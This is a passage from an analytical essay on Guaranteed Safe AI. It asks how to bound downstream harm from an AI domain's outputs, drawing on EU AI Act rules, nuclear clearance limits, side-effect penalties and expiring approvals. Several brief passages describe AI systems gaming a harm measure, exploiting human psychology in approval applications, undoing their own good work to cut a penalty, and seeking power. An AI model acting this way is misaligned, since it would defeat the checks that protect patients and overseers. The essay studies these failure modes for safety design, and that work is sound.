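The AI may get better at passing the test without getting better at avoiding harm. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measure which normally tracks harm can stop doing so when a system optimises for it. A laboratory that trained its AI on past approvals might get molecules whose side effects appear just after trials usually end, even if no one intended it. If an AI can exploit human psychology, it would also be unwise to let it write the application for approval.

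Regulators can use AI as well, and they could charge laboratories enough to pay for more reviewers. So the premise that nobody else prevents the harm is mostly false for drugs at present, largely true for data and code, and likely to become truer wherever the number of outputs grows faster than anyone's capacity to check them.

### Outputs in the EU AI Act

Under Article 2 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024, the Act applies to providers and deployers outside the EU if people use the system's output in the EU. As in *Finch*, effects still matter when the operation that causes them is moved elsewhere. For example, a company in Berlin can't avoid the Act by having a contractor in Singapore rank job applications with AI and send back the list.

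The Act's term "output" covers only some of what crosses a domain's boundary. The Act's examples are predictions, content, recommendations and decisions. A ranking of job applicants is clearly an output, but a chip from an AI-run factory in Taiwan probably isn't, even if the AI chose every setting on the machines that made it.

Article 2 also exempts AI systems and models, "including their output", if they are developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. An AI that does only research in a drug laboratory would therefore be exempt, along with the molecules it proposes. This again leaves downstream effects to other laws, which is easier to defend for drugs than for data. The law on medicines applies if a company turns one of those molecules into a medicine, but there may be no comparable law if the laboratory publishes a dataset with a harmful error.

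The Act requires providers of the high-risk systems it covers to consider the risks of intended use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse. This is fairly close to the distinction between oil and steel. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments proposed in November 2025, would have postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems, but would not have changed the rule about outputs used in the EU or the research exemption.

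### The solvent order and the road deaths

The case for covering downstream harm is strong when the output has a predictable use, the AI's choices make a real difference to the harm, and no gate stands in the way. The remaining objection is that there may be nowhere to stop. Every effect has further effects, and a specification that covered all of them would rule out almost any action.

This could happen if ARIA's harm formula, which sets a limit of 10⁻⁴ on the chance that anyone comes to harm because of the AI, were applied to everyone in a city where about 30 people a year die on the roads.

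The AI in the drug laboratory orders a bottle of solvent. The delivery van, which would otherwise have stayed in its depot, makes one driver miss a green light. That driver reaches the next junction 40 seconds late and delays several others, who delay more drivers. After a few weeks, many journeys in the city are happening at slightly different times. A fatal crash often depends on two people being in the same place in the same second. About 30 people still die in crashes over the following year, but some of them are not the people who would have died without the order.

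Let q be the share of the 30 victims who would have survived if the AI had not ordered the solvent. The expected number of such people is 30q. If the crashes are independent, the probability of at least one is approximately

1 − e^(−30q)

| Share of victims who change | Probability of at least one new victim |
|---|---|
| All | Over 99.99% |
| 1 in 10 | 95% |
| 1 in 100 | 26% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% |
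| 1 in 300,000 | 0.01% |

The order passes only if it changes fewer than about one victim in 300,000. The world has roughly 1.19 million road deaths a year, so if the disturbance spread everywhere, the limit would be about one in 12 billion. A similar number of people survive because of the order, but the formula never offsets harms with benefits, and only a controller that does nothing is certain to pass.

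The formula uses the same unknowns, ω, in both histories, but whether this prevents the problem depends on how the modeller defines them. If ω contains the weather and each driver's habits, the van changes who meets whom. If ω instead contains the fact that a certain cyclist has a fatal crash on 3 May, the crash happens in both histories and doesn't count. The second model makes sense for an order of solvent, but it would be absurd for an AI that controls the city's traffic lights.

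Philosophers have discussed the same difficulty in ethics. In "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000), James Lenman imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman. She turns out to be a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Lenman argues that ordinary actions also have enormous unknown effects, largely because they change who is later born, and that we can foresee only a tiny part of an action's total effects. If an action's total consequences determine whether it is right, we seem to have almost no idea which actions are right.

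A natural reply is that the unknown effects cancel out. Lenman was not convinced that we are entitled to assume this, but Hilary Greaves defended a version of the reply in "Cluelessness" (2016). Greaves separates simple cases from complex ones. In a simple case, such as helping an old lady across the road, either helping or not helping might lead to a disaster centuries later, and we have no reason to think one more likely to do so than the other. We can then reasonably decide based on the effects we foresee.

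The solvent order is a simple case in this sense. Apart from the small risk that the van itself hits someone, nobody in the city has reason to think the order made their own death more likely. The objection therefore defeats a specification based on whether any particular person ends up worse off, but it is much weaker against one based on how much the AI's action raises people's risks, judged in advance.

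Complex cases are harder. Suppose the laboratory designs a cheap new antibiotic. It would save patients now, but doctors might prescribe it too freely, farmers might give it to healthy animals, and bacteria might become resistant to related drugs that other patients need. We have some evidence about each effect, but some are good and others bad, and no symmetry justifies treating them as equal. Greaves thinks this kind of cluelessness remains a serious problem, and a verifier can't solve it by calculating more carefully, because nobody knows the numbers the calculation needs.

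Hatfield-Dodds has a related complaint, that guaranteed safe AI in general moves the problem instead of solving it, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would prefer people to spend that time listing their worries and examining each threat directly. This is good advice for the antibiotic, since a list containing resistance, overuse and farm animals would probably be more useful than a single probability of harm.

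Difficulty with remote effects isn't a reason to ignore nearer ones. In *Seven County*, the parties agreed that the report didn't have to consider everything that would not have happened without the railway, but they disagreed about where to draw the line. The majority in *Finch* drew a line that included burning the oil and could exclude the aircraft made from a steelworks' steel. Any such line will be somewhat arbitrary, as a speed limit is, but it can still be useful.

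### Closed or useful

A shorter argument against bounded domains doesn't need the premises: closed domains are of little use. On this argument, a guarantee that depends on a closed domain has little value because it covers only domains of little use.

Both halves of this are true if "closed" means output closure, which rules out any benefit to outsiders from the AI's choices. But a proof about the plant needs only input closure, and a bound on the harm from its outputs also needs channel closure. The greenhouse that sells its lettuces can have both input and channel closure and still feed people.

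The argument therefore fails as an objection to proofs about the plant, but it does show that "this AI can't harm people outside" doesn't follow from "this domain is closed". The domain may be closed in the sense that makes the proof valid and still supply people outside with lettuce, drugs or electricity.

Proponents also cannot settle for domains that are closed in every sense, such as greenhouses that compost their own crops, because these would produce too little value. Dalrymple hoped that governments and companies would agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. In the thesis's simplified game-theoretic model, their incentive to agree depends on how long they must wait and how much they earn in the meantime. The thesis's targets were a wait of less than 15 years and more than 5% of the value that unconstrained AI could produce.

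*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* predicts that the value will come from many separate applications, each with its own model, in areas such as grids, supply chains and research processes. Input closure is plausible in these areas, at least for the first few systems.

As such systems become common, they will begin to disturb each other. Dalrymple's thesis mentions that a lockdown during an epidemic changes the demand for electricity. Suppose that one AI only outputs recommendations to a government on epidemics, and another runs the grid, with a proof based on several years of ordinary demand. If the government follows a recommendation to close offices, millions of people will start using electricity at home during the day, and demand may leave the range that the proof covers. This can happen even when both systems meet their specifications. To keep the proof valid, the grid's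 operators would have to include the other AI's possible recommendations in their model.

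## Ways to write a specification for what leaves the domain

No grid operator can put every other AI system, and everyone who follows its advice, into one world model, so a workable specification has to deal with the outside in terms a verifier can check at the boundary. Designers could calculate a limit from a model of downstream effects, allow only certain types of output, include people in the world model while assuming very little about them, penalise side effects, or approve outputs for a limited time and monitor their effects.

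### Clearance from a nuclear site

A closed nuclear power station is much like a bounded domain whose outputs could end up anywhere. It can leave behind thousands of tonnes of barely radioactive steel and concrete. Regulators let some of this material leave their control, a step called clearance. After "generic" clearance, anyone may do anything with it, so the steel could become a saucepan and the concrete part of a house.

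The International Atomic Energy Agency sets the target in terms of harm. Under its *Application of the Concept of Clearance* (2023), cleared material should give nobody more than about 10 microsieverts a year in reasonably foreseeable circumstances. A microsievert is a unit of radiation dose, weighted by how much each kind of radiation damages the body. People receive roughly 2,400 a year from natural sources, so 10 is about a day and a half's worth.

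An inspector at the gate can't measure a dose that someone will receive next year. What the inspector can measure is becquerels per gram, the number of atoms that decay each second in a gram of material. The IAEA's *Derivation of Activity Concentration Values for Exclusion, Exemption and Clearance* (2005) shows how to get from one to the other. It describes people who might come into contact with the material, including a landfill worker, a foundry worker, a truck driver, a toddler playing on a public square, a family drinking from a well and someone living in a house made partly of rubble. For each radioactive substance, it calculates the yearly dose that each of them would get from material with 1 becquerel per gram. The worst case sets the limit:

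limit = permitted yearly dose / yearly dose from 1 becquerel per gram

If the worst scenario gives 100 microsieverts a year, the limit is 10/100 = 0.1 becquerels per gram.

For example, rubble containing 1 becquerel of sodium-22 per gram would give someone 0.694 microsieverts an hour in a house whose walls and ceiling were made entirely of it. The IAEA assumes that rubble makes up a tenth of the building material and that the resident spends 4,500 hours a year at home, which gives 0.694 × 0.1 × 4,500 = 312 microsieverts a year. Some of the sodium decays during construction and over the following year, so the dose falls to about 255. If the allowed dose is 10 microsieverts a year, the limit would be 10/255, or 0.039 becquerels per gram.

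The IAEA repeats the calculation with less likely assumptions and a looser target of 1,000 microsieverts. If the resident never goes out and rubble makes up half the material, the dose is about 2,480 microsieverts and the limit is 0.4. The stricter limit, 0.039, applies. The IAEA then rounds it to a power of ten, because the models don't justify more precision, and publishes 0.1. At that level the resident would get about 25 microsieverts, which is still "of the order of" 10.

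Two features of this method would be useful for AI systems. First, it allows for several sources of risk. The IAEA started from 100 microsieverts a year as a trivial risk, then divided by ten because one person might be exposed to several sources. Second, with a threshold for trivial risk, analysts know when to stop. ARIA's harm formula has no such stopping point when someone applies it to a whole city.

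The method also accounts for harm that grows after the material leaves. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241, which is more dangerous to inhale. After about 60 years, less than a tenth of the original radioactivity remains, but the dust is more harmful than at the start. The IAEA therefore counts the largest amount of each decay product that builds up within 100 years.

Operators may average their measurements over a large mass, but to prevent cheating, the IAEA says they shouldn't cut up a large object just to get the pieces through. A laboratory could cheat in a similar way by splitting a dangerous recipe into several reports.

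However, meeting the limits doesn't prove that nobody will get a higher dose. The 2005 report says that its scenarios exclude worst cases and situations that affect very few people. The 2023 guide calls the same scenarios "bounding", which seems slightly too strong. The guide also warns that the limits may not suit very large quantities of material, such as excavated soil, because the models assume dilution with other material. In the bound δ + η, an inspector can make δ small by measuring the rubble carefully, but η depends on assumptions about how people build houses and how long they stay in them.

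The IAEA took a different approach to natural radioactivity, because a target of 10 microsieverts would have forced regulators to control ordinary building materials and even the use of land in many areas. It looked at concentrations in soils around the world, set a limit of 1 becquerel per gram for most natural radioactive substances, and accepted doses of up to about 1,000 microsieverts. A limit on an AI's outputs could cause the same problem if it allowed much less risk than ordinary products carry. For example, it could prevent an AI-run factory from making kitchen knives.

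### What would replace the dose

Clearance works because the inspector can measure something at the gate, a model can convert the measurement into harm, and harms from different sources add up. The addition is simple. If material contains several artificial radioactive substances with concentrations C₁, C₂ and so on, and their limits are L₁, L₂ and so on, it may leave only if

C₁/L₁ + C₂/L₂ + … ≤ 1

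Rubble with one substance at 60% of its limit and another at 50% has a total of 1.1 and has to stay.

For a chip design, the counterpart of dose could be the expected number of serious accidents a year. Suppose that the target is at most one a year worldwide, and that the worst plausible scenario puts the chip in the brakes of ten million cars, where half of all dangerous failures cause an accident. Each chip may then fail dangerously with a probability of at most

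1 / (10,000,000 × 0.5) = 2 in ten million a year

Engineers could test a design against that figure. The ten million is the weak point, because nobody controls how many people copy a design once it is public. Each copy is as dangerous as the original, unlike rubble, which usually becomes less concentrated as it spreads.

A drug has a natural candidate too, the ratio of the concentration in a patient's blood to the lowest concentration known to cause damage. This would catch a crude poison but not an unknown kind of damage, since nobody would have measured the concentration that causes it.

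The harm from findings is harder to measure. Cryptographers can at least count the steps that an attack on a cipher needs, but a larger reduction in steps doesn't always do more harm. An attack that cuts the number from 2²⁵⁰ to 2²⁰⁰ harms nobody, because 2²⁰⁰ steps are still far too many to carry out. An attack that cuts it from 2⁹⁰ to 2⁶⁰ saves a far smaller factor but could expose millions of people's messages. The damage also depends on who uses the cipher and how fast they can replace it. Nor can the harms of separate findings simply be added, since two harmless findings can together make a dangerous recipe. For most findings, I doubt there is a unit of harm like the microsievert.

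### Allowing only listed types of output

A specification can avoid measuring harm by restricting the form of what leaves the domain. For example, Britain's grid operator normally has to keep the frequency of the electricity supply within 1% of 50 hertz. A verifier can check this using a model of the generators and the network. It doesn't need to model appliances such as toasters, because manufacturers already design them for that range.

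Whoever wrote the standard years earlier had to know about conditions outside the domain. The method works well when people outside have agreed to accept anything of the listed type and their equipment does what the agreement assumes. In August 2019, lightning struck a British transmission line, several generators disconnected, and the frequency fell to 48.8 hertz. Dozens of trains around London shut down. They were supposed to cope with that frequency for a short time, but their software, which even a perfect model of the grid would not have included, stopped them at 49 hertz. Technicians had to go out and restart many of them.

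The list must also cover everything that matters about an output. Electricity can be supplied at exactly 50 hertz but at a price that causes 100,000 car chargers to start at once. The operator could add a type for prices, such as "no more than 5% above or below the price five minutes ago", but would have to know something about how drivers respond to prices to choose the 5%.

The drug laboratory has more trouble finding a useful type. Chemists looking for a drug that people can swallow often prefer molecules lighter than 500 daltons (a dalton is roughly the mass of a hydrogen atom), because heavier ones tend to be poorly absorbed. The nerve agent VX weighs 267 daltons, so it would meet that limit. Weight, like most other simple features of a molecule, is a poor guide to whether the molecule is poisonous.

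A specification can restrict information to a very narrow type, such as a yes-or-no answer. This limits what one answer can do, but many short answers can together convey as much as a long one, and data in a harmless-looking format can still carry a hidden trait into another model. Specifying an output by type works best for a standard commodity and worst for something new, which limits its use in research laboratories, since their purpose is to produce new things.

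### Loose bounds on what people do

Designers can instead extend the world model to people outside without trying to predict them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling human behaviour with "nondeterminism", which here means a set of possible behaviours with no probabilities attached to the choice between them. If H is that set, the verifier has to show that

the probability of harm ≤ the limit, for every behaviour h in H

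This is an example of overapproximation. The set H may contain things people would never do, but it must include everything they might do. Adding an absurd behaviour to H can make a proof harder to find, but it can't make a correct proof wrong. Leaving out a real behaviour is much worse, because the verifier may then approve a controller that fails the first time somebody behaves that way.

If 100,000 car owners can each charge or not charge at 11 p.m., and all the cars draw power from the same line, the line's load depends only on how many are charging. The verifier then needs to check just 100,001 totals, from none to all of them, instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ combinations. Since more cars always mean more load, checking the largest total is enough.

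Suppose the line can carry 2,300 megawatts, other customers use 1,700, and each car draws 7 kilowatts. If H allows all 100,000 cars to charge at any price, the load could reach 2,400 megawatts, so no price is safe under this model. The verifier would reject every controller that can't disconnect the cars, including one that would work well for fifty years.

The operators could tighten H by assuming that at most 80,000 cars ever charge together, which gives 2,260 megawatts and lets a controller pass. They would need a good reason to believe this, because owners who all see the same price don't decide independently, and one popular charging app could move most of them at once. Records from the past few years may not include an evening when that happened. If each owner instead decided independently by tossing a coin, 80,000 would be an extremely cautious limit, since the chance of more than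 51,000 cars charging would be under one in a billion.

Medicines are a more extreme case of the problem. If H includes a patient swallowing a month's tablets in one evening, no verifier could approve paracetamol. The specification could add a condition, such as "no liver damage if the patient takes at most twice the stated dose", and leave larger overdoses to someone else. The maker could instead make large overdoses harder, for example by selling smaller packs. Britain reduced the number of paracetamol tablets in a pack in 1998, and Hawton and colleagues later estimated that deaths from paracetamol poisoning in England and Wales fell by about 43% over the next 11 years. Smaller packs made the dangerous part of H less likely but not impossible, which a model with probabilities could take into account.

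*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes another way to handle an overly cautious bound, in this case for DNA synthesis. Its test for entry into human cells would reject many useful sequences, so the proposal adds a search for an antibody that neutralises each protein the test flags. The synthesiser would refuse a sequence only if nobody can find such an antibody. This allows more useful work by adding a remedy outside the laboratory, but safety then depends on clinics being able to detect the threat and make the antibody in time.

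The loosest option is to have no world model at all and require the specification to hold in every possible world. Dalrymple and colleagues put this at the top of their scale for ranking world models. "This program sorts any list correctly" might meet that requirement, at least as a statement about the program, but "This aspirin tablet won't hurt anybody" can't, because there are possible worlds where aspirin is fatal to everyone.

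### Penalties for side effects

From about 2017 to 2020, researchers tried to teach AI systems to avoid changing things without listing everything they shouldn't change. An early attempt was Armstrong and Levinstein's low-impact objective, U = u − μR, but calculating the penalty term R required millions of facts about the world. Researchers later looked for a penalty that an AI could calculate from its own situation.

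Krakovna and colleagues proposed "relative reachability" in 2018. The AI pays a penalty for making states of the world harder to reach than they would have been under a baseline:

penalty = average over states s of max(R₀(s) − R(s), 0)

R(s) measures how easily the AI can reach state s from where it is now, and R₀(s) measures how easily it could have reached s from the baseline. Suppose the model of a laboratory has 100 states, and 40 of them involve a rare cell line. If the AI uses up the last vial, it can no longer reach those 40, and the penalty is 0.4. The penalty for moving a chair is almost zero, because the AI can move it back.

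The choice of baseline strongly affects the AI's incentives. If the baseline is the starting state, the AI has a reason to stop other people from changing anything. If the baseline is what would have happened had the AI never acted, the AI may undo its own good work. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' examples, an AI earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The AI can then reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt, since the vase would have broken if the AI had never acted. A medical AI with this baseline might cure a patient and then let the patient die. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, instead of from the beginning, removes this incentive.

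Turner and colleagues' "attainable utility preservation" uses goals instead of states. The designers give the AI a few extra goals, which may be random, and penalise any action that changes how well it could pursue them:

penalty = average over extra goals i of |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(doing nothing)|

Qᵢ is how well the AI expects to do on goal i if it takes the action and then pursues that goal. The penalty counts gains in Qᵢ as well as losses, which discourages the AI from acquiring power. In 2020, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested this method in SafeLife, a puzzle game full of fragile patterns. They found that one randomly generated extra goal was enough to reduce the damage considerably while the AI still did its task, even though the AI was never told what to protect.

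Neither penalty handles downstream effects well, because both measure what the AI itself can still do. Suppose the laboratory's AI sends out a molecule that will damage people's livers in ten years. Every state of the laboratory is as easy to reach as before, and the AI can pursue its extra goals just as well, so both penalties are zero. To make either penalty positive, the designers would have to include patients in the model, which was the difficulty they hoped to avoid.

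A large enough reward can also outweigh a penalty. Dalrymple and colleagues require a specification to have a limit on how well a system can satisfy it, so that the system can meet it completely and stop trying to do better. A penalty that the AI trades off against its task never gives the AI a point at which it can stop.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) keeps parts of these ideas but replaces the single weighted sum with five separate objectives in strict order of priority. The first three are deferring to people, keeping the off switch available and telling the truth. A version of Turner's penalty comes fourth and the task comes last, so no amount of success at the task can make up for violating a higher objective. Nayebi proves that the chance of a violation stays bounded even if the AI has learned each objective slightly wrongly.

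*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) changes whose options count by proposing an AI that tries to increase people's ability to achieve a wide range of goals, with extra weight on people who have little power. This goal is much closer to what a patient outside the laboratory would want. It also requires a world model that includes the patient, because the AI has to calculate what the patient could do with and without the drug.

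### Approval that expires

The remaining method is to limit how long anyone relies on the model, since it may be wrong. Under this method, a controller is certified only for a short period. Dalrymple and colleagues propose that it then be shut down or moved to a safe mode unless it passes verification again.

An operator can approve outputs conditionally, as the European Union does with some medicines. The EU can approve a medicine for an urgent need before the evidence is complete. The approval lasts one year at a time, and the company has to keep supplying data to renew it. The regulator doesn't need to know every side effect at the start, but it needs to hear about them, recognise that the medicine caused them, and be able to stop further sales.

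In the backup-controller design from *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, the verifier checks at least two steps ahead that a rescue is still possible. A chip factory could similarly release a new design in batches small enough to recall, and send out each batch only after the previous one has worked for a while. For example, it could send 1,000 chips to customers who agree to report faults before it sends a million to everybody.

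Monitoring fails when harm appears long after exposure. Suppose that 1,000 people a month start taking a drug that injures 1% of them. If the injury appears at once, doctors should see about three cases in the first nine days. If it takes ten years to appear, 120,000 people will have started the drug before the first case, and about 1,200 of them will be injured even if the company withdraws it immediately, because withdrawal protects only people who haven't taken it yet.

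A harm's cause is harder to spot when the harm is a common illness. Merck withdrew the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) in 2004, after five years on the market, when a placebo-controlled trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. A doctor whose elderly patient has a heart attack has little reason to suspect a painkiller, so individual reports could easily have failed to reveal the pattern.

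A factory can recall faulty chips by serial number, but no one can track down every copy of a published finding. Retracting a false claim corrects it for readers who notice the retraction, but people who have read a true finding will still know it. If a laboratory publishes a working attack on a cipher and then withdraws the paper, the withdrawal mostly draws attention to the paper.

For a finding, the useful time limit is a delay before release. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, normally gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Anthropic likewise told HAWK's designers about its attack the month before announcing it. A laboratory can also keep some control by answering questions about its data instead of handing over copies. It can then switch off the service if something goes wrong, though people will keep the answers they already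 have.

### How small risks add up

Each of these methods can approve outputs one at a time and still allow a great deal of harm in total. Suppose that a laboratory releases 10,000 outputs, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of harming someone. The chance of at least one harm is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 63%

To keep the total risk below 1 in 10,000, the threshold in ARIA's example formula, each output's risk could be at most about 1 in 100 million. Testing can't establish a risk that low, because it would take about 300 million trouble-free uses of an output to support the figure with 95% confidence.

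The result changes if the harms are not independent. Suppose all 10,000 outputs share one possible flaw, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance of existing and would make every output harm someone. The expected number of harms is still one, but the chance of any harm is now only 1 in 10,000, which is right at ARIA's threshold instead of thousands of times above it. The formula counts a case with one victim the same as a case with ten thousand, so it strongly favours the arrangement that could produce a catastrophe. A specification for a large number of outputs should therefore limit the size of the worst case as well as the chance of any harm.

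Errors in the world model add up over time in the same way. If a model has an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong at each step, the probability that it is right throughout 1,000 steps is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 37%

Approving the AI for 100 steps at a time raises the chance of an error-free period to 90%. But the chance of ten error-free periods in a row is still 37%, so the expiry date alone doesn't reduce the number of errors. The time limit helps only if reviewers look for errors between periods instead of merely signing the renewal. If each review finds every error in the model, an error lasts for at most 100 steps instead of perhaps 1,000.

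A regulator could adapt the clearance rules to handle accumulation. The IAEA divided its trivial dose by ten to leave room for other sources. A regulator could similarly divide an acceptable total risk among all the laboratories and factories that contribute to it, giving each operator an annual limit that every release would count towards. But the factor of ten was a judgement about how many sources one person would meet, and with AI systems that number could grow a hundredfold while the rule stayed the same.

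### Choosing methods for the laboratory, the factory and the grid

| Method | What someone must know about the outside | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Limit from a downstream model | How people come into contact with the output, and how much it harms them | Needs a unit of harm, which most findings lack |
| Listed types | What people outside can safely accept, when writing the list | Says little about new kinds of output |
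| Loose bounds on behaviour | Everything people might do, but not how likely it is | May reject every useful system |
| Side-effect penalties | Enough to model other people's options | Misses harm that doesn't affect the AI's own options |
| Expiring approval and recall | How to notice harm and trace its cause | Comes too late for delayed harm or anything people can copy |

The grid is the easiest of the three running examples to specify. A frequency band covers the electricity, and loose bounds can cover the drivers if the operators also limit how fast prices may change. Time limits suit the grid well because the controller can pass verification every day and a bad price lasts only five minutes. Operators can't undo what happens in those five minutes, but they can get a better price in the next interval. The hardest part is justifying the maximum number of cars, and operators who can't justify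 it should have a way to disconnect some chargers.

In the chip factory, a list of allowed output types is useful for checking what a chip does, since a verifier can prove that a layout does the arithmetic in its description. A limit on dangerous failures, like the one for car brakes, can cover faults in use, and serial numbers on batches make a recall possible. The factory could also limit how much helium its AI may order in a month, which requires only a rough idea of the market. These measures don't control what customers do with working chips, which the factory can influence only by restricting who gets them.

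The drug laboratory needs different rules for different outputs. The ratio of a molecule's expected concentration to its toxic concentration could determine whether it is allowed into a first trial. The trials work like approvals that expire, because each one exposes more people only if the last one went well. Side-effect penalties might stop the AI from wasting rare cells, but they would add almost no protection for patients.

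All five methods work worst for the laboratory's findings and data. There is no agreed unit for measuring the harm they could do, a list of permitted formats does little to control their content, and they can't be recalled once released. A sensible rule might be to sort them by how much damage they could do if copied, publish the harmless ones at once, and hold the rest until someone outside the laboratory has reviewed them. If the reviewers can't keep pace with the AI, publication of much of its work will be delayed.
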